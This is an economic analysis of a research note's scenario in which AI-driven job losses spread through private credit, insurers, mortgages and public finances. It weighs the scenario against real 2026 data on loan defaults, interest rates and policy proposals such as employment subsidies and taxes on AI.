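Lenders usually base the size of a company's loan on its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Young software companies often have hardly any, so private credit funds lent against their subscription revenue instead, expecting customers who had built their work around a program to keep paying for it. Vukelj (2026) explains in *Private Credit* that these recurring-revenue loans normally switch to earnings-based tests after a few years. A borrower that loses its subscribers to AI fails both the revenue tests and the earnings tests.

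The note's example is a real loan to Zendesk, which sells software for handling customer complaints. Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Led Group Provides $5 Billion of Debt for Zendesk* (2022) put the package at about $5 billion, as the note does, though only $3.75 billion was a term loan and Zendesk could draw the rest later. The starting yield was about 8.5 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Private Lenders Set Yield on $5 Billion Zendesk Loans at 8.5%* (2022), or roughly $319 million a year in interest on the term loan. In the scenario, AI agents settle complaints without anyone opening a ticket. By September 2027, Zendesk has broken the terms of the loan, which lenders value at 58 cents on the dollar.

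Citrini Research concedes that private credit should survive this, because investors have committed their money for years and can't pull it out in a panic. The funds also borrow less than banks do, relative to their own money. Suppose a bank holds $100 of loans, funded with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money. If it loses $2, its remaining $8 supports only $80 of loans at the same ratio. It then has to shed $18 of good loans. After the same loss, a fund that started with $50 of its own money and $50 of borrowed money would have to shed only $2.

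The note's argument therefore depends on life insurers, which owe most of their assets to policyholders and so are more like the bank. Apollo, KKR and Brookfield, three large investment firms, each bought one. The insurers sell annuities, which pay savers an income later, and invest part of the money in loans that their parent companies arrange. The industry calls such long-term money "permanent capital", a phrase Blue Owl uses about itself in a case study of its loan to Zendesk. Citrini Research points out that much of this money is the retirement savings of ordinary households.

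The insurers also pass some of their risk to reinsurers in the same group that are based in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, where the rules let them hold less capital. Suppose the rules require $8 of capital for $100 of loans at home but only $5 offshore. A $6 loss on those loans would wipe out the offshore reinsurer's capital, while an insurer at home would still have $2 left.

| Link in the chain | Real | Invented |
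|---|---|---|
| Software loans | Private credit funds lent against subscriptions, including to Zendesk in 2022 | Zendesk breaks its loan terms in September 2027 |
| Life insurers | Apollo owns Athene, KKR owns Global Atlantic and Brookfield owns American Equity | Moody's gives Athene a negative outlook, and Apollo's shares fall 22% in two days |
| Offshore reinsurance | Insurers pass risk to reinsurers in their own group | The loans default, and nobody can tell who bears the losses |
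| Regulators | State regulators decide how much capital insurers must hold | New York and Iowa move to demand more in November 2027, so insurers must raise money or sell |

The last step is the weakest. Annuity holders don't usually all withdraw at once, so the forced sales by insurers depend on regulators tightening the rules in the middle of a slump. Regulators could phase the new rules in over several years, and they would have an obvious reason to, since a slower change would put less pressure on insurers to sell.

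The losses on the loans themselves would be fairly small. Citrini Research puts private credit at over $2.5 trillion. If a fifth of that is lent to software companies, a quarter of those loans default, and lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar, the lenders lose $50 billion, or about 0.15 percent of American GDP. If they all had the fund's ratio, they would have to shed another $50 billion of loans. With the bank's ratio, they would have to shed another $450 billion. So the damage depends mostly on who holds the loans, which is the part of the system outsiders know least about.

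### Medallia, a real Zendesk

Something close to the Zendesk story happened to Medallia in the spring of 2026, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. Medallia sells software that collects customer feedback. The private-equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in 2021 for $6.4 billion, partly with a recurring-revenue loan of about $2 billion from Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and others.

Octus' *PIK, Nonaccrual, Swap* describes what happened to the loan next. Medallia could add part of its interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. This and further borrowing for acquisitions raised the balance to $2.8 billion. Medallia missed the targets that would have turned the debt into an ordinary loan. At the end of 2025, the lenders refused to let it keep deferring interest, which raised its annual payments to about $300 million, while it earned about $200 million. The lenders then took over the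 company.

Funds were slow to recognize the loss, as Citrini Research would have expected. One Blackstone fund valued the loan at 98 cents on the dollar at the end of 2023, 94 a year later and 78 at the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026, another Blackstone fund valued it at 60, almost the same as the fictional figure for Zendesk in Citrini's note. Valuations also differed between lenders in November 2025, when an Apollo fund valued the loan at 77 cents and a fund co-managed by KKR valued it at 91, according to Bloomberg's *Apollo, KKR See Record-Wide Gap on Valuing Stressed Private Loan* (2025).

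AI probably didn't start Medallia's trouble, though it may have made the end worse. Blackstone blamed poor execution by Medallia, according to Private Equity Wire's *Blackstone private credit fund marks down Medallia loan*. Blackstone lends to many software companies and has an interest in this explanation, but the dates support it. Medallia was missing its targets in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising and AI could not yet replace much software. But *Private Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, observed that Medallia's closest competitor, Qualtrics, had also come under pressure, which bad management at Medallia can't explain.

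The consequences were also milder than in the note. Thoma Bravo and its co-investors lost about $5 billion. The lenders' loan was worth 61 cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of about $1.1 billion for them. KBRA had estimated that a default would raise its measure of private credit defaults from 2.2 to 2.5 percent, since many lenders each held a piece. Medallia stayed in business with much less debt. The lenders put in another $150 million, some of it for AI, according to With Intelligence's *Thoma Bravo hands Medallia to lenders in one of biggest private equity*.

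### Private credit in the rest of 2026

Estimates of private credit's exposure to software depend partly on which companies are counted. KBRA DLD's *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026) counts only companies that sell software by subscription. Only 27 percent of the loans to those companies in 2025 were based on recurring revenue, down from 51 percent in 2023, so new loans like Zendesk's were about 2 percent of the market. Randall's *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (2026) counts all software and puts it at 20 percent or more of the loans at many funds. Octus found more than 30 percent at business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to smaller firms and often raise money from individual investors. The note's figure of 7 to 13 percent, which executives in the scenario quote to calm investors, is at the low end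 of these estimates.

Defaults rose during the year, mostly outside software. Randall reports that the default rate measured by the rating agency Fitch reached a record 6 percent in the second quarter. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which defines defaults differently, counted 3.7 percent of borrowers in default in the third quarter, up from 2.5 percent. By loan value the rate was 1.5 percent, because small borrowers defaulted most often. Noto (2026) adds in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* that about 98 percent of the increase by value came from borrowers breaking a condition of their loan, such as a limit on debt, rather than missing a payment. Lenders often forgive such breaches. Health care had the highest default rate, at 7.1 percent of borrowers, followed by consumer companies. Houlihan Lokey attributed the health-care defaults to companies borrowing too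 much to buy other companies, a cause unrelated to AI.

Some of the strain doesn't show up as default. At BDCs, the share of loans on which borrowers can add interest to the debt rose from 5.4 percent in early 2022 to 9.8 percent in early 2026, according to research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that Randall cites. Medallia had such a loan for years before the company failed. Alvarez & Marsal reported that Ares, another large lender, cut the value of three software loans by 13 to 18 cents on the dollar in the first quarter.

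Investors other than those in the note also tried to withdraw their money. The ten largest BDCs without a stock-market listing received requests to withdraw an average of 14 percent of their assets in the second quarter. They can refuse anything above 5 percent, and most did. With Intelligence reported that requests at one Blue Owl fund with heavy exposure to software had reached almost 41 percent in the first quarter. The limits worked as intended, since a fund that pays out 5 percent doesn't have to dump its loans. But an investor who asked for $14,000 might get $5,000 and have to wait for the rest, which could hurt if she had just lost her job.

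In April, the International Monetary Fund warned that defaults could lead to wider worries about indebted companies exposed to AI, but it expected the effect on the financial system to be contained because only some private credit funds let investors withdraw (IMF, 2026). Funds open to individuals held about $654 billion in early 2026, roughly a quarter of the note's total for private credit.

Lenders did become more careful about software. It made up 15 percent of direct lending to companies owned by private-equity firms in 2026 up to early October, down from 22 percent in 2025. Vukelj traces the change to the first quarter, when Anthropic's Claude Cowork made investors fear that companies would build their own programs and cancel their software subscriptions. The note makes almost the same argument. Lenders' caution matters because a large group of loans comes due by 2028 (PitchBook, 2026),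 and borrowers that can't find new lenders will depend on their existing ones to give them more time.

But money was plentiful across private credit as a whole. Funds raised $190 billion in the first half of the year, 53 percent more than a year earlier. For a spiral to develop, lenders would also have to pull back from healthy borrowers, and there was little sign of that.

Private credit also lends to the companies that build AI. In October, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell to distressed levels, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The IMF's main worry about AI that month was a market fall that begins when AI investment and profits disappoint, which is nearly the reverse of the note's scenario. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*,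 Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) describe this risk and review 14 deals in which AI companies finance one another, with about $650 billion of debt that depends on promises of future revenue. A lender with loans to both software companies and AI builders has some protection, because AI good enough to ruin the software companies should keep the data centres busy. The data centres do stay busy in the note, so lenders should have healthy loans to offset the bad ones.

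### Mortgages that were sound when the bank made them

The second chain, through mortgages, could be much larger. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed borrowers would keep earning roughly what they earned when they applied. In the scenario, the borrowers in trouble have excellent credit scores, around 780, and made 20 percent down payments, but then lost their salaries to AI.

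These borrowers don't default straight away. They live on savings for a few quarters, borrow against their homes, draw on their retirement accounts and stop buying anything they can do without. These cuts hurt consumer spending even while the mortgages are paid and banks lose nothing. Someone who gives up restaurants, holidays and home repairs to make every mortgage payment is the indebted loser in Krugman's condition.

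When borrowers stop paying, their homes come up for sale in places where the likely buyers have the same problem. In the scenario, prices by June 2028 are down 11 percent from a year earlier in San Francisco, 9 percent in Seattle and 8 percent in Austin.

Citrini Research contrasts this with 2008, when "the loans were bad on day one". Before that crisis, lenders had given mortgages to many people who could never have afforded them, and investors worldwide held securities made from those loans. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because many borrowers with good credit also defaulted after 2008, once they had lost their jobs and their houses were worth less than they owed. Sound loans can fail in any deep enough recession. A recession that hit the best-paid borrowers hardest, and after which their salaries did not recover, would be new.

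The model that Chen later replaced calculates the chance of default in the scenario as Φ(−ln r / σ), where r is income divided by debt payments, σ measures how much income varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the chance that a random drop in income leaves someone with less than they owe that year. With r at 1.5 and σ at 0.2, a 20 percent pay cut raises the chance of default from 2 to 18 percent.

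But an r of 1.5 means that debt payments take two-thirds of the borrower's income, and few lenders would call such a loan a prime mortgage. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a borrower whose debt payments take a third of income.

| Fall in income | Chance of default if payments start at two-thirds of income | Chance of default if payments start at one-third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Almost 0% |
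| 20% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 40% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 92% | 2% |
| 75% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The formula leaves out taxes and groceries, so the true result is probably between the two columns. It depends heavily on how far pay falls. The note's product manager, who loses 75 percent of her salary, defaults in either column unless someone else in her household can pay. Most of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania, who lost about 25 percent, would have kept up with a prime mortgage.

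A borrower who can't make her mortgage payments can also sell the house. Suppose she bought it for $1 million with $200,000 down, and its price falls 11 percent, to $890,000. After selling costs of 6 percent, she has about $837,000, enough to repay the full $800,000 loan. She loses most of her down payment, but the bank loses nothing. Prices would have to fall about 15 percent before the sale no longer covered the loan, and further for anyone who bought years earlier.

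Chen lists three conditions for such defaults to become a national crisis. The loss of income must be permanent, it must hit many borrowers at the same time, and they must be unable to refinance or change the terms of their loans. AI could plausibly cause the first two. The third depends on interest rates and house prices. If rates fall in a slump, refinancing becomes easier for borrowers who still have enough income to qualify.

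To cause a national crisis, the losses would also have to spread beyond the cities where they start. Citrini Research writes that earlier mortgage crises came from reckless lending, rising interest rates or the collapse of a local industry, and that none of these applies in its scenario. But the scenario's delinquencies begin in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin, which looks a lot like the collapse of a local industry. House prices fell by 40 percent in Detroit when car manufacturing declined in the 2000s, and by 30 percent in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. These falls were disasters for both cities, and Houston's brought down many savings banks, but neither caused a national mortgage crisis by itself.

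In the scenario, mass unemployment and the crash in shares come before any mortgage crisis, so the other links have to explain nearly all of the slump. In June 2028, the memo reports that "we are not yet in a full-blown mortgage crisis," and delinquencies are well below their 2008 levels. Citrini Research expects the mortgage market to crack later that year only if its fears come true, in which case shares might end up 57 percent below their peak.

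Nothing in 2026 had tested this chain of events. Unemployment was low and savings were still high in the summer, so few prime borrowers had suffered the kind of income loss on which the argument depends. Low mortgage losses in such a year would be weak evidence of how the same borrowers would cope without their salaries.

### Losses of $15 trillion to $72 trillion

*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from the Predistribution Initiative, estimates the financial damage in four scenarios, with unemployment ranging from 4.4 to 20 percent. In the mildest, called Light, there is no net job loss, but about 16 million workers move into insecure work and lose a combined $160 billion in pay. According to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, the paper includes this scenario because the quality of jobs can decline even if their number doesn't.

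| | Light | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.4% | 20% |
| Fall in GDP | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Fall in the value of shares | $13.6–17.2 trillion | $57.4–66.0 trillion |
| Fall in the value of corporate bonds | $0.8 trillion | $2.5–3.8 trillion |
| Corporate defaults | $0.3 trillion | $0.9–1.1 trillion |
| Household defaults | $0.13–0.15 trillion | $0.7–1.0 trillion |
| Total | $15–18 trillion | $62–72 trillion |

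The paper also estimates losses for pension funds and insurers, but these overlap with its other loss estimates because pension funds and insurers own many of the same shares and bonds. In both scenarios, more than 90 percent of the total comes from falling share prices. The headline range is therefore mostly a guess about the stock market, and the defaults discussed at length in the note account for little of it.

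The guess looks too gloomy. Shares lose 20 to 25 percent in the Light scenario, although GDP falls only 1 percent, and 83 to 96 percent in the Aggressive one. But if labour's share fell from 56 to 46 percent, as in the note, owners' income would rise about 9 percent even if GDP fell 11.5 percent. Frightened investors might still sell, and not all of that income belongs to companies with listed shares, but it is hard to see why shares would become nearly worthless.

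The paper points to falling share prices, which are probably the financial channel that matters most for spending. It values American shares at about $69 trillion. A 38 percent fall, as in the note, would wipe out $26 trillion. If shareholders spend three cents less for each dollar they lose, consumption would drop by almost $800 billion a year, or more than 2 percent of GDP. That is about 16 times the $50 billion that lenders lost in the example of defaulting software loans.

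## Whether central banks and governments could stop the spiral

Citrini Research accepts that a central bank could rescue the lenders. In the memo, rate cuts and bond purchases can address the "financial engine" of the crisis, but layoffs continue because an AI agent can still do the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Governments could send money to people who have lost their salaries, but government revenue relies on taxing those salaries. By early 2028, federal tax receipts in the scenario are 12 percent below the official baseline, and in June politicians are still arguing over what to do.

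The displacement spiral continues only if total spending falls, and policy can hold up spending without giving anyone their old job back. The scenario's comparison between a product manager earning $180,000 and an AI agent costing $2,400 a year is fair, and no interest rate can close that gap. But if policy keeps spending up, she might find work at $90,000 with a company that is expanding. She would have lost half her pay, and the country would be more unequal, but there would be no slump to cause the next round of layoffs.

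### A slump or a boom from the same technology

A central bank normally makes up for weak demand by cutting its interest rate. This can fail if the rate reaches zero before demand recovers, or if high inflation makes the bank unwilling to cut. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe how AI could cause both problems, starting with inflation.

In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a lot because they enjoy being wealthy. AI lets companies use machines for more tasks, which lowers the labour share of income from 60 to 57 percent over a few years. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners consume and invest the same amount as before, so their income stays at $40 in an economy that started at $100. That $40 is now 43 percent of all income, so total income must have dropped to $93.

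If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, companies build the machines that make AI productive, and output rises by 10 percent. Fornaro and Wolf's equations give these results once the economy has settled down:

| | Before AI | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
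| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The same technology leaves workers almost 12 percent poorer in the slump and about 4.5 percent richer in the boom. The slump is an extreme case, since no central bank would let employment fall by 13 percent without responding, and Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting it. The American labour share has also fallen by about three points since 2024, on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, without a slump.

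Full employment is harder to maintain at the beginning. Machines have taken over some of the work, but companies haven't yet built enough of them to make the remaining workers much more productive. Companies will employ everyone only if real pay falls, by about 4.4 percent if the whole change in the example happens at once. Employers rarely cut wages in dollars, so prices have to rise to bring real pay down. A central bank that won't accept the inflation has to keep interest rates high and let some people lose their jobs.

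This conflicts with the common view that AI will lower inflation by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf mention Kevin Warsh, who held that view and became chairman of the Federal Reserve soon afterwards. (The note, published months before he took office, already has him chairing the emergency meeting of November 2027.)

The natural rate of interest also rises at first, because companies borrow to buy machines. Once they finish, it falls below its starting level, because workers receive less of the economy's income. If it falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate to match, and the economy is stuck with weak demand, which economists call a liquidity trap.

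### How far the Federal Reserve could cut

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the natural rate ends up only about 0.8 percentage points lower. This leads to a liquidity trap only because they start that version with a real interest rate of 0.5 percent on safe bonds and don't let that rate go below zero.

In late 2026, American rates were much higher than that. Inflation-protected ten-year government bonds yielded 2.93 percent on 3 December, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). In Fornaro and Wolf's equations, a ten-point shift from wages to profits, the size of the one in the note, lowers the natural rate by about 2.3 points, which would still leave it above zero. The calculation is rough, partly because the same shift makes the economy in their model over 40 percent richer, which nobody expects by 2028. In practice, real rates can also go somewhat below zero as long as prices are rising.

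In the scenario, bond investors see the slump coming before shareholders do. The ten-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3 to 3.2 percent in the four months after the job-openings report of October 2026. At a steady pace, it would have been about 3.9 percent in early December. The actual yield rose back above 5 percent at the start of that month and stood at 5.05 percent on 4 December, according to 方 (2026), in *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低*.

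This prediction has failed so far. That failure doesn't refute the whole argument, because Fornaro and Wolf's model also has high interest rates while companies are investing heavily in automation. But it suggests that investors in December 2026 were not expecting consumer spending to collapse.

The two-year yield, which roughly reflects where investors expect the Federal Reserve's rate to be over the next two years, was 4.83 percent. The Fed therefore probably had room to cut by about four percentage points, somewhat less than the five it cut in 2007 and 2008. If the AI investment boom is holding interest rates up, rates would fall when the boom ended, leaving the Fed less room to cut just as demand weakened.

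The Fed also wasn't planning to cut rates. U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 85,000, but unemployment was only 4.0 percent. Analysts still expected the Fed to raise its rate the following week, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026).

### Unemployment that lower rates might not cure

Two days after the note came out, Fed governor Lisa Cook gave a speech that seems to support it. She said that ordinary monetary policy might not be able to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation (Federal Reserve, 2026). She thought education and training might work better.

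Suppose AI replaces financial analysts. Lower interest rates lead people to have more houses built, but an analyst can't retrain as an electrician in a month. Electricians get busier and charge more, while the analysts stay unemployed.

This is a serious problem, but it differs from the one in the note. In Cook's case, demand is strong enough to push up prices, and the people looking for work have the wrong skills. In the note, demand is so weak that the memo warns of a "deflationary spiral". A central bank facing falling prices can cut rates without worrying much about inflation. Cook's argument therefore supports Citrini Research's claim that the Fed can't bring back lost careers, but it gives little reason to doubt that the Fed could support spending.

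Warsh made a similar distinction in November, when he described three possible futures. According to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026), the best has strong growth and close to full employment. In another, growth is above average but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows. None of the three matches the note's scenario, in which AI succeeds and spending collapses. Another governor, Christopher Waller, thought the note exaggerated AI's effect on jobs, according to Longport's *Federal Reserve Governor warns*.

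Most officials were more worried about inflation. Cook said in July that inflation concerned her more than employment did. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reported that many of Warsh's colleagues were open to more rate rises, and that several blamed data centres for raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that permanently faster productivity growth could keep interest rates higher even if inflation fell, because companies would want to invest more.

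Lenzu (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* why nobody can be sure whether the natural rate will rise or fall. In the standard model, it rises with expected growth in the economy's productive capacity. If AI permanently raises that growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, the natural rate rises by about one percentage point under common assumptions. A one-off gain in capacity raises it only temporarily. Fear of job loss and a shift of income to people who save more both lower it. The Fed can't observe the natural rate directly, so it could easily keep its own rate too high without realising it.

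The Fed handled a similar problem well in the late 1990s, when its chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted calls to raise rates sharply because he believed computers had increased what the economy could produce. Lenzu thinks he was right, since unemployment fell without lasting inflation, although the boom in share prices still ended in a crash. Lenzu's worst case for AI is harder to handle. Companies become less efficient for a time as they reorganise around AI, which raises costs, while hopes for the technology push up share prices. Raising interest rates might then burst the bubble, and cutting them would add to inflation.

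If the spiral did begin, falling inflation would probably be the best evidence that the problem was weak demand. But inflation would still be high at the start, so the Fed might lose several months before it was convinced.

### Paying companies to employ people

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts alongside interest rate cuts. A subsidy restrains prices by lowering the cost of employing someone, and it gives workers more to spend. In the version they study, a tax on owners funds the subsidy.

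In their example, a subsidy of 5 percent of wages would bring the labour share back to 60 percent. To reverse the note's fall from 56 to 46 percent, the subsidy would have to be about 18 percent of wages and would cost 10 percent of GDP. It would return to workers the full amount that had moved to owners. Payroll taxes take about 15 percent of most American wages, so abolishing them would not be quite enough.

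An 18 percent subsidy would not save the product manager's job either, because her employer would still pay about $148,000 for work that an agent does for $2,400. The subsidy would help more with jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper, and with work that AI can't do. When the economy is at full employment, a subsidy raises consumption and forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which discourages investment, but in a slump it encourages investment because companies expect more customers.

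### Why falling tax receipts help at first

In the short run, the fall in tax receipts cushions the loss of income, although Citrini Research treats it as a reason why the government can't help. If the product manager pays 30 cents of each extra dollar in tax, her tax falls by about $40,000 when her income falls by $135,000. She then has about $95,000 less to spend, and the government can borrow to replace the lost tax and keep spending. Unemployment benefits cushion the loss further.

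These automatic stabilisers weaken the spiral considerably. In the earlier example where companies also moved 20 cents from wages to profits for each dollar of lost output, an initial loss of $1 grew to about $3.70. If taxes and benefits absorb 30 cents of each dollar of lost income, it grows to only about $2.05. This works only if the government lets its deficit grow. The federal government can, but Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that state and local governments have to keep their operating budgets close to balance. California, for example, would have to cut spending or raise taxes during the slump. The note is more convincing on this point, since states that depend on income tax are among the first to get into trouble in its scenario.

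Ordinary unemployment insurance replaces only a small share of a well-paid worker's income. In 2020, California paid at most $450 a week, which would have replaced 13 percent of the product manager's salary. Congress then added $600 a week to everyone's benefits for four months. With that supplement, she would have received 30 percent of her salary, while someone who had earned $50,000 a year would have received more than their old pay.

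Partly because the US government sent a first round of cheques to most households that spring, total after-tax income rose in 2020 even though unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April. People were soon buying more goods than before the pandemic, though many still had no job. This is the best evidence that governments can restore spending without restoring work. Congress had approved two more rounds of cheques by March 2021. The payments probably contributed to the inflation of 2021 and 2022, but that is a sign that they raised demand.

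Offsetting the lost spending in the scenario would take government support on a scale similar to the pandemic's. By Imas's figures, the shift from wages to profits cuts consumption by 7 percent of GDP. To make up for that, the government would have to borrow about 7.8 percent of GDP a year and pay it to workers, who would save a tenth of it. During the pandemic, the government's deficit reached 15 percent of GDP, according to the note.

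Citrini Research replies that everyone understood the pandemic deficits to be temporary, whereas AI will not go away. That is a good objection to borrowing for decades, since ten years of such payments would add about 78 percent of GDP to a federal debt that, according to Dynan and colleagues, already stands at 101 percent. But it is a weak objection to borrowing for two or three years while Congress works out a permanent solution. In the scenario, investors lend to the government for ten years at 3.2 percent, which gives little sign that they doubt it can repay them.

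### How much revenue depends on wages

In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) calculate that individual and payroll taxes brought in 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. This overstates how much of the revenue depends on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. The true share is probably closer to the figure of about three quarters reported in Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*.

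The note's 12 percent shortfall in federal revenue is plausible given its other assumptions. Federal revenue is about 17 percent of GDP. If three quarters of it comes from labour, the average tax rate is about 23 percent on labour income and 10 percent on the rest. Moving 10 percent of GDP from wages to profits then costs the government about 1.3 percent of GDP, or 8 percent of its revenue. If GDP is also 4 or 5 percent below the baseline, the total shortfall is about 12 percent.

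RAND's simulations include a case where AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and one where it replaces all human labour. Price and Suresh vary whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what the AI costs to run. Even if workers find new jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect government revenue to fall about as much as it does in a recession. If AI companies make large profits, the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match what the government collects from wages. If AI is cheap, there may be few profits to tax, and falling prices would shrink tax receipts further.

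Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, are more optimistic. In their scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion higher than it would otherwise be, even though the labour share falls. Their result differs from RAND's mostly because they assume the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year, which creates much more income to tax, whereas RAND concentrates on lost jobs. In Citrini's scenario, fast growth comes first and a recession later, so federal receipts might well rise before they fell. Axios pointed out that even the gain Iselin and Nunn project is small beside the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office expects for 2030.

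Growth would not automatically pay for generous transfers either. In the mildest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, everyone's income rises in proportion, and after 30 years the debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Only 2 points of that come from higher revenue relative to GDP. About 30 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, including spending on benefits for people who have already retired. If Congress raised that spending in line with incomes, as it usually has, most of the improvement would disappear.

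### Taxing AI or owning it

The note describes two fictional bills. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers directly, using borrowed money and a tax on inference (the computing AI does to answer a request). The Shared AI Prosperity Act would pay households dividends from a public claim on AI's returns, structured as something between a national investment fund and a royalty.

The note's example company cuts $30 million of wages and increases its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. These figures give an idea of how much the inference tax could raise, assuming the AI supplier passes the whole tax on to its customers.

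| Tax on AI | Cost with fewer staff | Cost with the old staff | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 million | $105 million | $0 |
| 20% | $94 million | $106 million | $4 million |
| 95% | $109 million | $109.75 million | $19 million |
| 150% | $120 million | $112.5 million | $7.5 million |

A 20 percent tax makes up for the tax revenue lost when this company's wages turn into profits. But even a 95 percent tax raises less than two thirds of the $30 million needed to replace the wages themselves, and at a rate above 100 percent the company keeps its staff instead. That would protect their jobs, as the automation tax discussed earlier is meant to, but the country would give up the savings from AI. The government would therefore have to borrow much of the money for the Transition Economy Act, as Citrini Research seems to recognise.

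The other bill could raise more, but only if it covered the right companies. A claim on "intelligence infrastructure" would cover the half of the lost wages that this company pays to its AI supplier, but not the half it keeps as profit. A fund that owned shares in all kinds of companies would cover both.

Imas's public wealth fund could work this way, though it would have to be enormous. To pay out 10 percent of GDP, or about $3.3 trillion a year, from a 5 percent return, it would need about $66 trillion, nearly the value of the American stock market. A smaller fund could help, but funds take time to build. Alaska set up its oil fund in 1976 and paid the first dividend to residents in 1982. No such fund would be ready for a crisis in 2028 unless the government started very soon or took shares from companies.

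Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess several real proposals of this kind in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, including taxes on robots, computing power and tokens. They warn that very advanced AI could shrink both labour income and people's consumption, so a sales tax would not be a permanent solution. Global Government Forum's article also reports advice to delay some reforms until AI systems are far more autonomous, because introducing them earlier would do more harm than good. A tax on computing power, for example, makes AI more expensive for a hospital that uses it to help doctors as well as for a company that uses it to replace staff.

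The technology think tank ITIF (2026) opposes any shift of taxes towards capital, arguing that displaced workers usually move into new occupations and that higher taxes on capital discourage investment. The investment argument is strong at full employment but weaker in the scenario, where companies have too few customers, because a tax on profits that pays for transfers would bring some of those customers back.

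### Whether governments would act in time

Governments have responded quickly to recent crises. In March 2020, Congress passed a package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. It approved tax rebates two months after a recession began in December 2007, though the larger stimulus took until February 2009. In the scenario, the United States has been in recession for about a year, unemployment is above 10 percent, a presidential election is five months away, and neither bill has passed. Doing so little for so long would be unusual, especially when many of the unemployed are well-paid professionals who know how to make themselves heard.

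Central banks and governments might act late because AI might cause no single event comparable to the pandemic or the collapse of a bank. Layoffs could spread over two years, with companies giving different reasons for them, while share prices rose. Congress has been slow even to collect information. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would only make companies report layoffs related to AI, and it has been stuck in a Senate committee since November 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News. A federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports stopped taking new applicants in 2022. Fortune (2026) mentions spending proposals from people as different as Senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but few proposals become law.

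Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused, and thinks people who lose their jobs for other reasons deserve help too. Higher benefits for everyone who is unemployed could also begin as soon as unemployment rose, whereas a programme for people who lost their jobs to AI would first have to identify them. Congress could pass the increase in advance, to take effect automatically once unemployment passed, say, 6 percent.

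In the note, laid-off professionals keep spending from their savings, which hides the problem but also gives governments some time to act. If that spending can last two or three quarters, help that arrives within that period could prevent much of the fall in demand. The rebates of 2008 and the payments of 2020 would have been soon enough by that standard, but the stimulus of 2009 would have been too late.
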